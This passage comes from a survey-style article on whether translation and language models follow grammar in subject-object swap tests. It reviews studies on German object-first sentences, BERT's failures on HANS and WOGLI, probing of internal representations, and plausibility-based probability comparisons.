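where *d* is the number of swaps between neighboring words needed to restore the original order, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large positive θ leaves sentences almost intact, θ = 0 makes every order equally likely, and a large negative θ reverses them. They drew one rearrangement for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length, so that the scrambling itself followed a rule that a model could learn.

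In every language, the next word became harder to predict as word order became less regular, but reversing whole sentences made little difference. The free-order languages, such as Czech and Finnish, were no more robust as a group than the fixed-order ones. Vocabulary statistics, such as how often words and word pieces occur, predicted the differences between languages much better than freedom of word order did.

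Mayer Martins and colleagues extended the 2021 work by Bisazza and colleagues to more languages and finer degrees of disorder. But they moved single words rather than whole subjects and objects, and they measured average predictability over ordinary text. Like a general translation score, that average doesn't show whether a model uses syntax or lexical shortcuts.

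## Do translation systems follow the grammar of real languages when it departs from the usual pattern?

The models trained on altered English could identify subjects and objects from case endings when word order gave no clue. Word order is rarely so uninformative in real languages. German has flexible word order, but the subject usually comes first. A model trained on German text can therefore be right most of the time by treating the first noun as the subject, even if it ignores grammar that sometimes marks a different noun.

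### Object-first sentences in German

In a German main clause, the verb comes second, and almost anything can come before it. Often this is the subject, but it can also be a time, a place or the object. "Der Hund bringt den Ball" and "Den Ball bringt der Hund" both mean that the dog brings the ball. In an object-first sentence, something other than position has to show who is acting:

| German | English | What identifies the subject |
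|---|---|---|
| Den Ball bringt der Hund | The dog brings the ball | Both articles |
| Den Ball bringt das Kind | The child brings the ball | "Den", which marks the ball as the object |
| Das Pferd drängt der Hund | The dog urges the horse | "der", which marks the dog as the subject |
| Das Kind suchen die Eltern | The parents are looking for the child | The plural verb "suchen" |
| Die Mutter sucht das Kind | The mother is looking for the child, or the reverse | Nothing in the sentence |

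In the last example, most readers will take the mother as the subject unless the context suggests otherwise.

A translator into English can't keep both the German word order and the active verb in "Den Ball bringt der Hund", because the word-for-word version, "The ball brings the dog", reverses the roles. The translator has to put "the dog" first or use a passive, "The ball is brought by the dog".

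### Choshen and Abend's test

Transformers had coped with random word order in case-marked English, and Choshen and Abend wanted to see whether this held for real German. They had two models translate their 99 object-first sentences into English. A native German speaker checked whether the subject and object were in the right places, ignoring other mistakes, such as a wrong verb.

One model was an ordinary Transformer. The other had a modified decoder, the part of the model that generates the translation. This decoder generated the English sentence together with its syntax tree, which had labeled links such as "subject of". One of its attention heads linked each word only to the word it depended on in that tree. The training data for this language pair contained about four million sentence pairs, roughly twice as many as Bisazza and colleagues had used.

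The table shows how many sentences each model got right. The percentages use the number of sentences that each word list produces.

| Case shows the role of | Sentences | Ordinary Transformer | Decoder with syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 36 | 6 (17%) | 6 (17%) |
| Subject only | 27 | 5 (19%) | 8 (30%) |
| Both | 36 | 10 (28%) | 13 (36%) |
| Total | 99 | 21 (21%) | 27 (27%) |

A system that picked the subject at random would get about 50 of the 99 right. The ordinary Transformer got 21, so it probably wasn't picking at random. Like the four-year-olds who interpreted passives as active, it seems to have applied a rule that usually works, that the first noun is the subject.

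The errors also don't look like a lexical shortcut. Word meaning alone was enough to tell the subject from the object in 54 of the sentences, such as the one about the child and the ball. All 54 are in the two lists with "den", where the ordinary Transformer got only 16 sentences right, so it got at least 38 of the 54 wrong. The model apparently treated the first noun as the subject, even when this meant that a ball brings a child.

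The test is too small to support much more than this. The 99 sentences use only 11 nouns and 5 verbs, so one troublesome word could affect many of them. Choshen and Abend also report no scores for the same sentences with the subject first. Both models translated some sentences as passives, which keep the German order and the meaning, but Choshen and Abend don't say whether they counted these as correct. If they didn't, the models did better than the scores in the table indicate.

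The syntax tree gave an advantage of only six sentences, which could easily be chance. There is also reason to expect little benefit here, because the tree describes the English output. "The ball brings the child" has a valid tree with the ball as its subject, and nothing in that tree shows that the translation does not reflect the German "den".

### Why German may be harder than case-marked English

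The German result is far worse than the Transformer's near-perfect score on randomly ordered, case-marked English. The amount of training data can't explain the gap, since the German model probably had more.

The most likely reason is how often each order occurs. In the synthetic text, the object came before the subject in half of the clauses that had both. In German main clauses, the share is only about 14% according to Reinig and Markert's figures, so the rule "the first noun is the subject" would be right 86% of the time. A model trained on the synthetic text therefore had to learn the case endings, while one trained on German could mostly do without them, particularly because many object-first clauses contain a pronoun or a lifeless object that makes it clear which noun is the subject.

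This is an inference, since nobody has varied the share of object-first sentences while keeping the German text otherwise the same. The two experiments also differ in other ways. The synthetic endings marked every subject and object, while German articles often don't. Even "der" and "den" are not fully reliable, because "der" also appears with feminine nouns in the dative and genitive, and "den" with plural nouns in the dative. The German models were also smaller, with four encoder layers and four decoder layers.

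Some recent evidence fits the idea that models learn case well when it is regular. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested language models trained on artificial grammars. Across 96 combinations of grammar and training setup, the models recognized the correct marking of objects 97.9% of the time on average, and they were at ceiling on the order of subject, verb and object. They did best, scoring 100%, with grammars that gave the object its own marker, and averaged 95.8% with grammars that marked the doer and left the object bare. These models didn't translate, but their results suggest that this kind of network can learn case marking and that a missing marker makes it somewhat harder to learn.

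### Restoring the expected sentence

A translation model can also depart from the grammar by "correcting" an unusual sentence. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) studied this by reordering English sentences and using OPUS-MT, a widely used family of free translation models, to translate them into German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Chinese and Japanese.

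The researchers used 16 kinds of reordering, in three groups:

- **Random (4).** These ignore grammar. They include shuffling all the words, shuffling one half of the sentence and reversing the whole sentence.
- **By part of speech (8).** These swap nouns with each other, verbs with each other or nouns with nearby verbs, for example.
- **By syntax tree (4).** These rearrange the sentence according to its grammatical structure, for instance by mirroring the tree.

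For each kind, they compared the translation of the reordered sentence with two references, using BLEU:

- robustness = average BLEU(translation of reordered input, original reference)
- faithfulness = average BLEU(translation of reordered input, reference reordered in the same way)

A system gets a high score for robustness if it restores the usual sentence, and for faithfulness if it keeps the new order in the translation.

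Robustness was higher than faithfulness for every target language and every kind of reordering. The models tended most strongly to restore sentences in the part-of-speech group, which includes the noun swaps. They also restored short sentences more successfully than long ones.

Restoring the usual word order is useful when the input is scrambled. Someone who types "come he said would He tomorrow" almost certainly means "He said he would come tomorrow". The Russian translation of the scrambled version matched the reference exactly, but the translation of the original did not. However, "The man bit the dog" is a grammatical sentence with one clear meaning, and a system that translates it as "The dog bit the man" turns a surprising report into a false one. Parthasarathi and colleagues use this example, and add that language learners may want to see their mistakes in the translation and that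 poets choose unusual word orders on purpose.

The noun swaps come closest to a subject–object swap test. They ranged in number from 654 for Chinese to 5,936 for Spanish, and on average the translations were closer to the original reference than to the swapped one. This suggests that the models often put the nouns back in their expected positions, but it doesn't show how often they reversed the roles in a grammatical sentence.

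A swapped sentence can still contain a grammatical cue to the original meaning. The paper's example turns "Tom said he couldn't find a decent place to live" into "Tom said a decent place couldn't find he to live". "He" is still a subject form, so a system that restores the original meaning is arguably following the grammar.

Second, a reordered reference may be a bad translation of the reordered English. For example, "The cat bit the dog" is "Die Katze biss den Hund" in German. Swapping the English nouns gives "The dog bit the cat", which is "Der Hund biss die Katze". The paper describes swapping single words, which would turn the German reference into "Die Hund biss den Katze", with the wrong articles. But its example moves the whole phrase "a decent place". Swapping whole phrases in the German reference gives "Den Hund biss die Katze", which is grammatical but still means that the cat bit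 the dog.

A perfect translation therefore loses points for faithfulness either way. If only the nouns move, it scores the same on both measures. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, "Der Hund biss die Katze" shares four words and one two-word run with "Die Hund biss den Katze", and the same number with the original reference, "Die Katze biss den Hund". The problem is smaller in French and Spanish, which don't mark case on nouns, although articles and agreement can still go wrong. The consistent tendency across languages is good evidence that restoring happened, but the scores can't be converted into an error rate.

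The two studies seem to point in opposite directions. In the German test, the models seem to have followed the usual word order even when this produced a translation in which a ball brings a child. In the English test, they often seem to have overridden word order in favor of a more expected meaning. The models may have fallen back on whatever was most common in their training text, which would explain both results. But the models, languages and scoring methods all differed, so the comparison doesn't show which cue is stronger in general. Testing that would require setting word order, case and word meaning against each other in the same system.

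### Tests of current systems

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a swap test of current large language models or commercial translators. Several recent studies come close, but none measures how often these systems reverse subject and object in sentences whose grammar makes clear which is which.

The annual WMT conference is the most obvious place to look for such tests. Its test suites are custom extensions of the general test, and each evaluates a particular aspect of the output in its own way (WMT, 2025). The 2025 suites covered gender bias, legal Hindi, nonstandard text, specialized terminology and difficult English–Russian translation.

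*Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020) used a WMT test suite of 5,514 German–English items covering 107 linguistic phenomena in 14 categories. A suite like this can show where a system's grammar is weak, but its category averages don't measure pair accuracy.

*Investigating the Linguistic Performance of Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Manakhimova, Macketanz and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same project, tested 39 systems submitted in 2024. It found that large language models translated English into German worse than conventional neural translation systems did. The weak points included punctuation, complex future tenses and "stripping", where a clause leaves out everything but one phrase ("Ann left, and Bob too"). Because German was the output language, the systems never had to work out who did what in an object-first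 German sentence.

The English–Russian suite in Manakhimova, Kunilovskaya and colleagues (2025), *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, has the same limitation. Its problems resemble those set for trainee translators in university courses. Translating into Russian requires the right case endings, but the English source shows subject and object by word order. General tests are even less likely to reveal an occasional reversal. The report on the main 2025 competition, by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

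The most relevant recent evidence comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), which tested more than 50 language models on round-trip translation. Each model translated 100 English sentences into 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three smaller language models rated how much of the meaning had survived, on a scale from 1 to 5. On a sample of 300 translations, their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional human annotators.

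The first version of the test was too easy, so Burkert and colleagues tried 133 harder sentences in seven languages, including Czech, Japanese, Fijian and Kinyarwanda. A leading model handled most of the suspected difficulties almost perfectly, including numbers, idioms and counterfactuals. Its only consistent weakness was keeping track of who did what, in both well-resourced and poorly resourced languages.

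This sounds like the failure that swap tests are meant to detect, but it occurred in a different kind of sentence. The difficult passages had two people of the same gender and pronouns that grammar alone couldn't resolve, so a reader had to infer who "she" was, as in "The manager met the auditor. She dismissed her concerns." The models also tended to omit the person doing the action rather than swap the roles. In the paper's example, "she dismissed his concerns" becomes "the concerns were dismissed". The researchers also tested whether models attributed one person's series of actions to two people, and found no consistent sign of it.

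A round trip can also hide the errors that a swap test should catch. For example, a model might translate "The dog bit the man" as "Der Hund biss der Mann", which marks both nouns as subjects. Translating this back in the same order gives the original English sentence, so the model would get a perfect score even though its German doesn't properly show who bit whom.

A second task in the same study tested grammar more directly. The models had to say whether sentences in 30 languages contained an error, such as a wrong case after a Czech verb. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evidently, a model can translate competently and still miss grammatical errors. But linguists had written these sentences to be hard for language models, and kept only those that at least two of five models got wrong. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how models handle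 ordinary sentences with "der" and "den".

**Constructed languages.** With artificial languages, researchers can test a model on grammar it can't have memorized. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, disguised Latin and French with ciphers and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, translate the disguised text. The prompt supplied the necessary dictionary entries and, in some conditions, passages from a grammar book.

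One set of 100 sentences was based on Latin sentences with case marking, such as "equus piratam timet" (the horse fears the pirate). When the model reasoned step by step, it translated 8% of them into English correctly with the dictionary alone and 16% with the dictionary and grammar passages. When translating from English, it never got more than 3% right. Further training on the French-based languages greatly improved its translations of those languages, but not of the Latin-based ones.

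These figures aren't role accuracies, because in translations into English a single wrong tense or plural made the whole sentence count as wrong, even if the horse and the pirate were in the right places. The subject also comes first in each of the four Latin sentences that Marmonier and colleagues print as examples, so a model could find it without understanding the case endings. A better test for this purpose would include object-first sentences such as "piratam equus timet", which also means "the horse fears the pirate", and score only the roles.

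Petty, Goe and Linzen tested a much stronger model, GPT-5, on invented languages, but the subject always came first in the source sentences. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) prompts a language model to add case markers to English sentences. To do this correctly, the model has to identify the subject and object, but English word order already shows which is which.

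The error rates of about 80% in the German test come from small models trained on a few million sentence pairs, so they shouldn't be applied to current systems. If object-first sentences were hard because they were rare, a model trained on far more German text should do better because it has seen many more of them, even if their share of the text is no larger. Testing current systems is the only way to confirm this.

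The tendency to restore expected sentences is harder to predict. Parthasarathi and colleagues found that robustness correlated with translation quality, but they seem to have compared sentences, not systems. The models were better at restoring the sentences that they translated well in normal order, which doesn't show whether better systems restore more. A stronger model might assign a higher probability to dogs biting men, or it might be better at detecting when a sentence means the opposite.

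## What have argument swaps shown about other language models?

A wrong translation shows that a model got the roles wrong, but not where it failed. If a model writes that the ball brings the child, it may not have detected the ending of "den", or it may have detected the ending and written the usual word order anyway. Researchers have also used swaps to test language models that don't translate. Some asked a model whether a sentence implies its swapped version, some searched a model's internal values for information about who did what, and some compared the probabilities a model gave the two sentences.

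### Does a sentence imply its reverse?

"The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", and a natural language inference model needs little more than the distinction between subject and object to get this right. A translation model has to put its nouns in some order, so its training constantly rewards attention to word order. Inference training may hardly reward it, so the task can show whether a model uses the information it has about word order even when training gives little reward for doing so.

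McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how rarely a model would go wrong by relying on shared words in MNLI, the standard English training set for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In 2,158 of its 392,702 sentence pairs, the second sentence uses only words from the first and follows from it. Only 261 pairs have this overlap without the second sentence following from the first. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence that is missing from the second, so a model could get them right by checking for words like "not".

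A model can therefore do well in training by answering "yes" whenever the second sentence adds no new words. McCoy and colleagues call this the *lexical overlap heuristic*. It is cruder than the lexical shortcut in translation because it doesn't involve determining who did what, even from word meanings.

The HANS test set contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The four models tested were trained on MNLI. One was BERT, which had already learned to fill in missing words in a much larger body of text. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test and 0% on the subject–object swaps in HANS.

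That 0% means BERT answered "yes" to every swap. One of the other models was bound to fail because it had no access to word order, but BERT had access to word order and didn't use it. On a sample from all 30 templates, crowdworkers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" or "no", so they weren't following the overlap rule.

The exact figure of 0% is partly due to chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI sentences, but their scores on swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%.

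Even the best run was only modestly better than guessing, so the overall finding holds. But a swap score from a single training run can be far from typical, and the ordinary test doesn't show when this happens.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts what later work found about the same 100 models. The models that did relatively well on the overlap examples used syntactic features, while the others behaved much like bag-of-words models. The two groups also lay in separate "basins" of the training landscape. Researchers can gradually change one model into another in the same basin without making it much worse at the training task, but they can't do this across basins. Training had apparently reached two different solutions that scored equally well on MNLI's own test.

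### Adding swapped examples to the training data

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, considered two explanations for BERT's failure. BERT might lack the necessary knowledge of syntax, or it might have that knowledge but not have learned that inference requires it. If the second explanation is right, a few examples should be enough to teach BERT to use syntax for inference, and the benefit should extend to other constructions.

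They took sentences from MNLI, swapped the subject and object, and labeled each new sentence as not following from the original. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Adding 101 such examples to the training data raised average accuracy on the HANS swaps from 19% to 53%. Adding 405, about 0.1% of the training set, raised it to 100%. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

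Examples with randomly shuffled words and random labels didn't help. BERT therefore needed examples that showed how word order changes meaning, not just evidence that shared words are an unreliable cue.

The table shows how often BERT answered "yes" for four other constructions in HANS, before and after adding 1,215 swapped examples. A good model would answer "yes" to all the true conclusions and none of the false ones.

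| Construction | True conclusions, before | False conclusions, before | True conclusions, after | False conclusions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 100% | 59% | 86% | 11% |
| Relative clauses | 99% | 67% | 89% | 17% |
| Conjunctions | 83% | 55% | 66% | 19% |
| Passives | 100% | 99% | 67% | 87% |

BERT answered "yes" less often in general, which accounts for some of the improvement on false conclusions. But for the first three constructions, the gap between true and false conclusions also widened. A rule about the order of the nouns can't explain all of this. In "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", the banker comes before the tourists, as in the false conclusion "The banker called the tourists". BERT still learned to reject most conclusions of this type. Min and colleagues reasonably conclude that BERT already represented some syntactic information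 but hadn't been using it.

BERT did worse on passive sentences after the extra training. It wrongly accepted "The senators helped the managers" as a conclusion from "The senators were helped by the managers" more readily than it accepted correct conclusions from passives. A reader who takes the first noun as the doer would make the same mistake, as four-year-olds did in Bever's experiment. The added examples were all active sentences, so they may have strengthened this tendency. Min and colleagues suggest that what BERT had learned about passives was too weak for a few examples to bring out.

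### The same question in German

WOGLI is a German inference set by Reinig and Markert. To pass, a model given "Der Arzt warnt den Kunden" must reject the swapped "Der Kunde warnt den Arzt" and accept "Den Kunden warnt der Arzt", which changes only the word order. The table's last column shows how much more often each model accepted the reordered sentences than the swapped ones.

| Model | Accepted swapped (wrong) | Accepted reordered (right) | Difference in points |
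|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| GBERT-large (German) | 73% | 88% | 15 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large (multilingual) | 54% | 65% | 11 |
| mT5-large (multilingual) | 31% | 36% | 5 |

A test with swapped sentences alone would have ranked mT5 first, because it rejected 69% of them. But it also rejected 64% of the reordered sentences, so it hardly distinguished a change of meaning from a change of word order. GBERT did best at telling them apart, though not well. (The results for the last two models come from single runs.)

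The training data probably contributed to these failures. Reinig and Markert trained the two BERT models and GBERT on a machine translation of MNLI into German. In the 38,090 simple clauses they examined from this translation, the object came first in only 1.8%, compared with about 14% in ordinary German main clauses. Most of these object-first clauses began with the pronoun "das".

GBERT showed some sensitivity to case. It rejected 33% of the swapped sentences when the new subject was a masculine common noun, whose article changes with case, and 22% when it was feminine. It also did better when a definite noun phrase came before an indefinite one, the more usual order in German. So its few correct answers came partly from grammar and partly from familiar word order.

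Reinig and Markert then added WOGLI examples to GBERT's training data, with both continuations for each starting sentence. They tested the model on held-out WOGLI sentences and on sentence types it hadn't been trained on.

| Test | Nothing added | 102 starting sentences added | 1,037 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOGLI sentences | 58% | 86% | 99.98% |
| Pronoun as subject | 53% | 78% | 99% |
| Dative object | 58% | 79% | 95% |
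| Direct and indirect object | 74% | 93% | 99.6% |
| Object first and roles reversed | 0.2% | 0.8% | 23% |

GBERT seems to have relied heavily on something like the rule "object first means yes", although the other rows alone would suggest that it had learned how German marks subjects and objects. The last row covers sentences such as "Den Arzt warnt der Kunde" (the client warns the doctor), which contain no new words or endings but break WOGLI's link between object-first order and the answer "yes". A model that had learned only "object first means yes" would score 100% on WOGLI and 0% in the last row. GBERT scored 23% there on average, with large differences between runs.

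The rule still requires some grammar, since a model must use case or agreement to recognize that the object comes first. GBERT had apparently learned to detect these forms but made the wrong prediction from them. The English examples had left a different gap by including no passives.

### Probing for subjects and objects

Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for information about subjects and objects inside BERT and GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word. A model may contain this information but fail to use it, and an inference score can't detect that. Each word enters these models as a fixed list of numbers. Twelve layers then revise the list, each adding information from other words in the sentence.

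To read the lists, the researchers used a *probe*, a small separate network that takes the numbers for one noun and estimates the probability that the noun is a subject. They trained a new probe for each layer on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary annotated English. Training a probe does not change the language model.

They trained another probe on the fixed lists alone, before the model had added position or context. This probe could use only the word's identity, so they used it to sort the nouns into typical subjects, such as "chef", and typical objects, such as "onion".

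When a noun had its typical role, the probes did well at every layer. When it had the other role, the probes for the early layers tended to predict its typical role instead. Accuracy on these nouns improved gradually over roughly the first half of the network.

Averaging over all nouns hides this change. Suppose 85% of nouns have their typical role, and a probe for an early layer is right about 95% of these but only 20% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

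0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.20 ≈ 0.84.

That looks like good knowledge of grammar, although the probe mostly follows the word.

The swapped treebank sentences test whether the later layers used word order or only the other words in the sentence. "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" contain the same words, but "onion" is the object in the first and the subject in the second. The probes from the later layers classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy, so word order must have affected how the models represented them.

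Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested further probes on sentences in which they had scrambled the words but moved none by more than two places. Nouns near the beginning mostly stayed there, but the probes did about as well as chance on nouns in atypical roles, so a noun's rough position would not have been enough to identify these roles.

A translation score could not have revealed this shift from the word to its position, because it measures only the output. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

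### Whole sentences and attention heads

Denning and colleagues got a less favorable result when they compared whole sentences in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. The last two have 7 and 8 billion parameters, compared with just over 100 million for each of the others. They took one list of numbers to represent each sentence and measured the similarity of two lists *a* and *b* by their cosine,

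cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

Researchers compared sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" with their passives ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and their reverses ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the reverse was generally more similar to the original than the passive was. People rated the passive as more similar, because who saved whom mattered more to them than whether the sentence was active or passive.

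This shows that roles influence the overall representation less than sentence structure does, but the representation may still contain them. Denning and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained classifiers on ten of the constructions to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient, then tested the classifiers on the other two.

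Most of these classifiers were right less than 60% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The best used the fifth layer of GPT-2 and averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the researchers held out.

This method may have missed some role information, as the researchers acknowledge. The classifiers were linear and received the difference between the two lists. Suppose one number in each list is +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman gives. The difference is then 0 for two sentences with the same giver and +2 or −2 for two with different givers. No single cutoff separates 0 from both +2 and −2, so a linear classifier using this difference would get at most 75% right, even though the original number identifies the giver perfectly. The researchers also tried putting the two lists end to end, but that doesn't solve the problem.

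The clearest evidence came from BERT's attention heads. A classifier using the weights of a single head was right 79% of the time. In most of the constructions, that head gave more weight to the link from the verb to the giver than to the recipient, whichever came first. Denning and colleagues could test this only in BERT, because words in the other three models can't draw on later words.

The two probing studies are compatible because they tested different representations for different information. Papadimitriou's probes classified single nouns as subjects or objects. Denning's classifiers had to identify the doer in both active and passive sentences from a summary of the whole sentence. A model could represent "author" as a subject in both "The author saved the lawyer" and "The author was saved by the lawyer" without its summary showing who did the saving.

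### Which sentence is more probable?

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues used swaps to test whether models give likely events a higher probability than unlikely ones. For models that predict the next word, such as GPT-2, they scored a sentence by adding up the log-probabilities of its words. For BERT and the similar RoBERTa, they hid the words in turn and added up the log-probabilities of the hidden words.

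The table shows how often the more plausible sentence of a pair got the higher score, with the range for five models.

| Pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| "The teacher bought the laptop" and its reverse | 93–98% | 100% |
| "The nanny tutored the boy" and its reverse | 74–84% | 95% |

The two sentences in a pair contain the same words, so a model can consistently prefer one only if word order affects its probabilities. The first result is therefore good evidence that these models use word order. The models did worse when both participants were people or other living things. This gap was smaller for larger models, but the largest, MPT with 30 billion parameters, still scored only 84% on such pairs.

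Having two living participants only partly explains the lower scores. The models also scored lower, at 86–93%, on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where the second event is unusual but possible. A boy tutoring a nanny is also possible, whereas a laptop buying something is not. People also rated the two sentences about the nanny and the boy closer together than the two about the laptop, but they still chose the more plausible sentence far more reliably than the models did.

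Kauf and colleagues included 134 control pairs in which either participant could plausibly be the doer, and these are the most relevant to a swap test. The models gave similar scores to both versions. This suggests that such pairs are balanced, but it doesn't show whether the models use grammar, since a model that ignored word order would also score both versions equally. Swap tests need an additional task, such as translation or inference, to show whether the model tells the two sentences apart.

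Even when one sentence in a swapped pair is more plausible, the probability a model gives it depends heavily on its words, and can be low just because one of them is rare. Replacing "teacher", "bought" and "laptop" with "instructor", "purchased" and "computer" hardly changes how plausible people find the event. Across many such replacements, people's ratings of the two versions had a correlation of 0.90, while the models' probabilities had correlations between 0.27 and 0.56.

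Rochereau, Sagot and Dupoux (2019), in *Neural language modeling of free word order argument structure*, used probabilities to test grammar rather than plausibility. They took 50 German sentences containing a clause such as "der Soldat dem Offizier einen Brief schreibt" (the soldier writes the officer a letter). By changing the order and case of the three noun phrases, they made 36 grammatical versions of each sentence, some of them absurd. They also made 108 ungrammatical versions in which one case appeared twice, for example with both the soldier and the officer marked as the subject.

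The German BERT separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the human raters did. It also accepted some implausible sentences and rare word orders that people barely accepted. An older recurrent network did worse than people and had trouble rejecting sentences with two subjects.

In WOGLI, by contrast, a German BERT accepted almost every swapped sentence. German BERTs can evidently detect case endings without using them for inference. But noticing that a clause has two subjects is easier than working out who wrote to whom, so the success of Rochereau and colleagues' model doesn't show that it could do both.

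### Why the results seem to conflict

BERT failed nearly every inference test with swaps, yet probes could identify subjects and objects from its later layers. Probes show what information is available inside a model, while inference tests show what information the model uses for a particular task. Probability comparisons show which sentences it assigns higher probability.

In principle, one model could produce all three results on the sentence "The onion chopped the chef". Its later layers could represent the onion as the subject. It could also give the sentence a low probability, correctly, since onions don't chop. And it could still classify "The chef chopped the onion" as following from that sentence, because its inference training had rewarded matching words.

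It took only 405 swapped examples to fix BERT's errors, which supports this account. That is far too few to teach a model English word order from scratch, but it was enough to make BERT apply what it had already learned.

A translation model needs the roles from the source sentence, has to use them when choosing each word, and may also have to overcome a bias toward more familiar sentences. When OPUS-MT restored scrambled sentences in the study by Parthasarathi and colleagues, it may have lacked information about the word order of its input, or it may have had that information and still produced a more probable translation. Comparing the outputs with reference translations couldn't distinguish these explanations.

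The same distinction explains why BERT's failure doesn't mean translation models will fail too. Bisazza and colleagues' Transformer was trained on far less text than BERT but scored almost perfectly on swap pairs, because training rewarded it for putting the French nouns in the right order.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2018 to 2023, and training has changed a lot since. Denning and colleagues published in 2025 but left out models further trained on human feedback, because they wanted to know what word prediction alone can teach. Reinig and Markert tried an early version of ChatGPT on 102 WOGLI pairs in February 2023. Its answers varied with small changes to the prompt, and even when they repeated the same question, so they drew no conclusion.

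Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested a more recent model, Qwen3-30B, along with two smaller Turkish ones. The sentences were ambiguous, like "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". Grammatically, either the model or the bodyguard could have run away, but the model is more likely. The 86 Turkish speakers in the analysis tended to choose the more plausible reading. Karakaş compared the language models' probabilities for two continuations, one for each reading, and found that plausibility had a weak, inconsistent or reversed effect.

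The grammar of these sentences leaves the answer open and only plausibility can settle it, so this isn't a swap test. The people and the language models also did somewhat different tasks. But the models made less use of plausibility than people did, which is a warning against assuming that language models always rely on it too heavily.

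## Does a high score show that a model has learned syntax?

The Transformer trained on ordinary English scored almost perfectly on the swap pairs, and Bisazza and colleagues consider success on them "an important sign of linguistic generalization ability". But English and French both put the subject before the verb and the object after it. A program that replaced each English word with its French equivalent and kept the word order would correctly translate both "The president thanks the minister" and "The minister thanks the president" without identifying the subject of either.

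The negative sentences need only one more step, which turns "does not thank" into "ne remercie pas". Bisazza and colleagues chose French partly because translating from English word by word fails in many cases. It fails for parliamentary debates, but a model can translate "The teacher does not respect the student" almost word by word.

Linguists usually mean more by syntax than word order. Words form phrases, phrases combine into larger phrases, and a whole phrase serves as the subject or object. In "The adviser to the president thanks the minister", the subject is "the adviser to the president", so the adviser, not the president, does the thanking. Linguists call this nesting *hierarchical structure*, and none of the 7,200 challenge sentences requires a model to represent it.

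### Rules that would pass

The altered versions of English partly address this objection, because word-by-word copying fails on most of them. The table shows what copying would produce for "The president thanks the minister" and the simplest rule that would work instead.

| Source language | Result of copying | Simplest rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, verb, object | Le président remercie le ministre | Keep the order |
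| Subject, object, verb | Le président le ministre remercie | Move the verb between the nouns |
| Verb, subject, object | Remercie le président le ministre | Move the verb between the nouns |
| Verb, object, subject | Remercie le ministre le président | Second noun, verb, first noun |
| Random order, unambiguous case | Depends on the order | Noun with the subject ending, verb, noun with the object ending |

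The Transformer scored almost perfectly on all five, so it can do more than copy. But every rule in the last column still deals only with three items in a row.

Transformers are good at learning such recipes, even arbitrary ones. Choshen and Abend (2019), in *Automatically Extracting Challenge Sets for Non-local Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, scrambled about 131,000 18-word German sentences in the same way, so that, for example, the twelfth word always came first. A Transformer that learned its own codes for word positions translated the scrambled sentences into English as well as the normal ones (24.9 and 24.8 BLEU). Scrambling lowered the score by 1.2 points for a Transformer with the fixed position codes that Bisazza and colleagues used, and by 2.7 points for a BiLSTM. A consistent reordering is evidently easy to undo, so success with verb-first or verb-last English is weak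 evidence that a model has learned grammar.

A high score on the swap pairs shows that a model doesn't rely on word associations alone, but the model could still be following shallow rules about word positions or endings.

Results on ordinary text give some reason to think the models learned more than this. The model for verb–object–subject order did almost as well on Europarl as the one for English order. Parliamentary sentences often have long subjects and objects, and in this order no verb separates them, so the model had to find where the object ended and the subject began. This evidence is only indirect, because BLEU penalizes such mistakes lightly.

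### Sentences that would separate the explanations

Slightly different sentences would show which rule a model follows:

| Construction | Example pair | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The president thanked the minister. / The president was thanked by the minister. | The first noun is the one acting |
| Relative clause | The president that thanked the minister left. / The president that the minister thanked left. | Each noun has only one role |
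| Distracting noun | The adviser to the presidents resigned. / The advisers to the president resigned. | The noun next to the verb is its subject |
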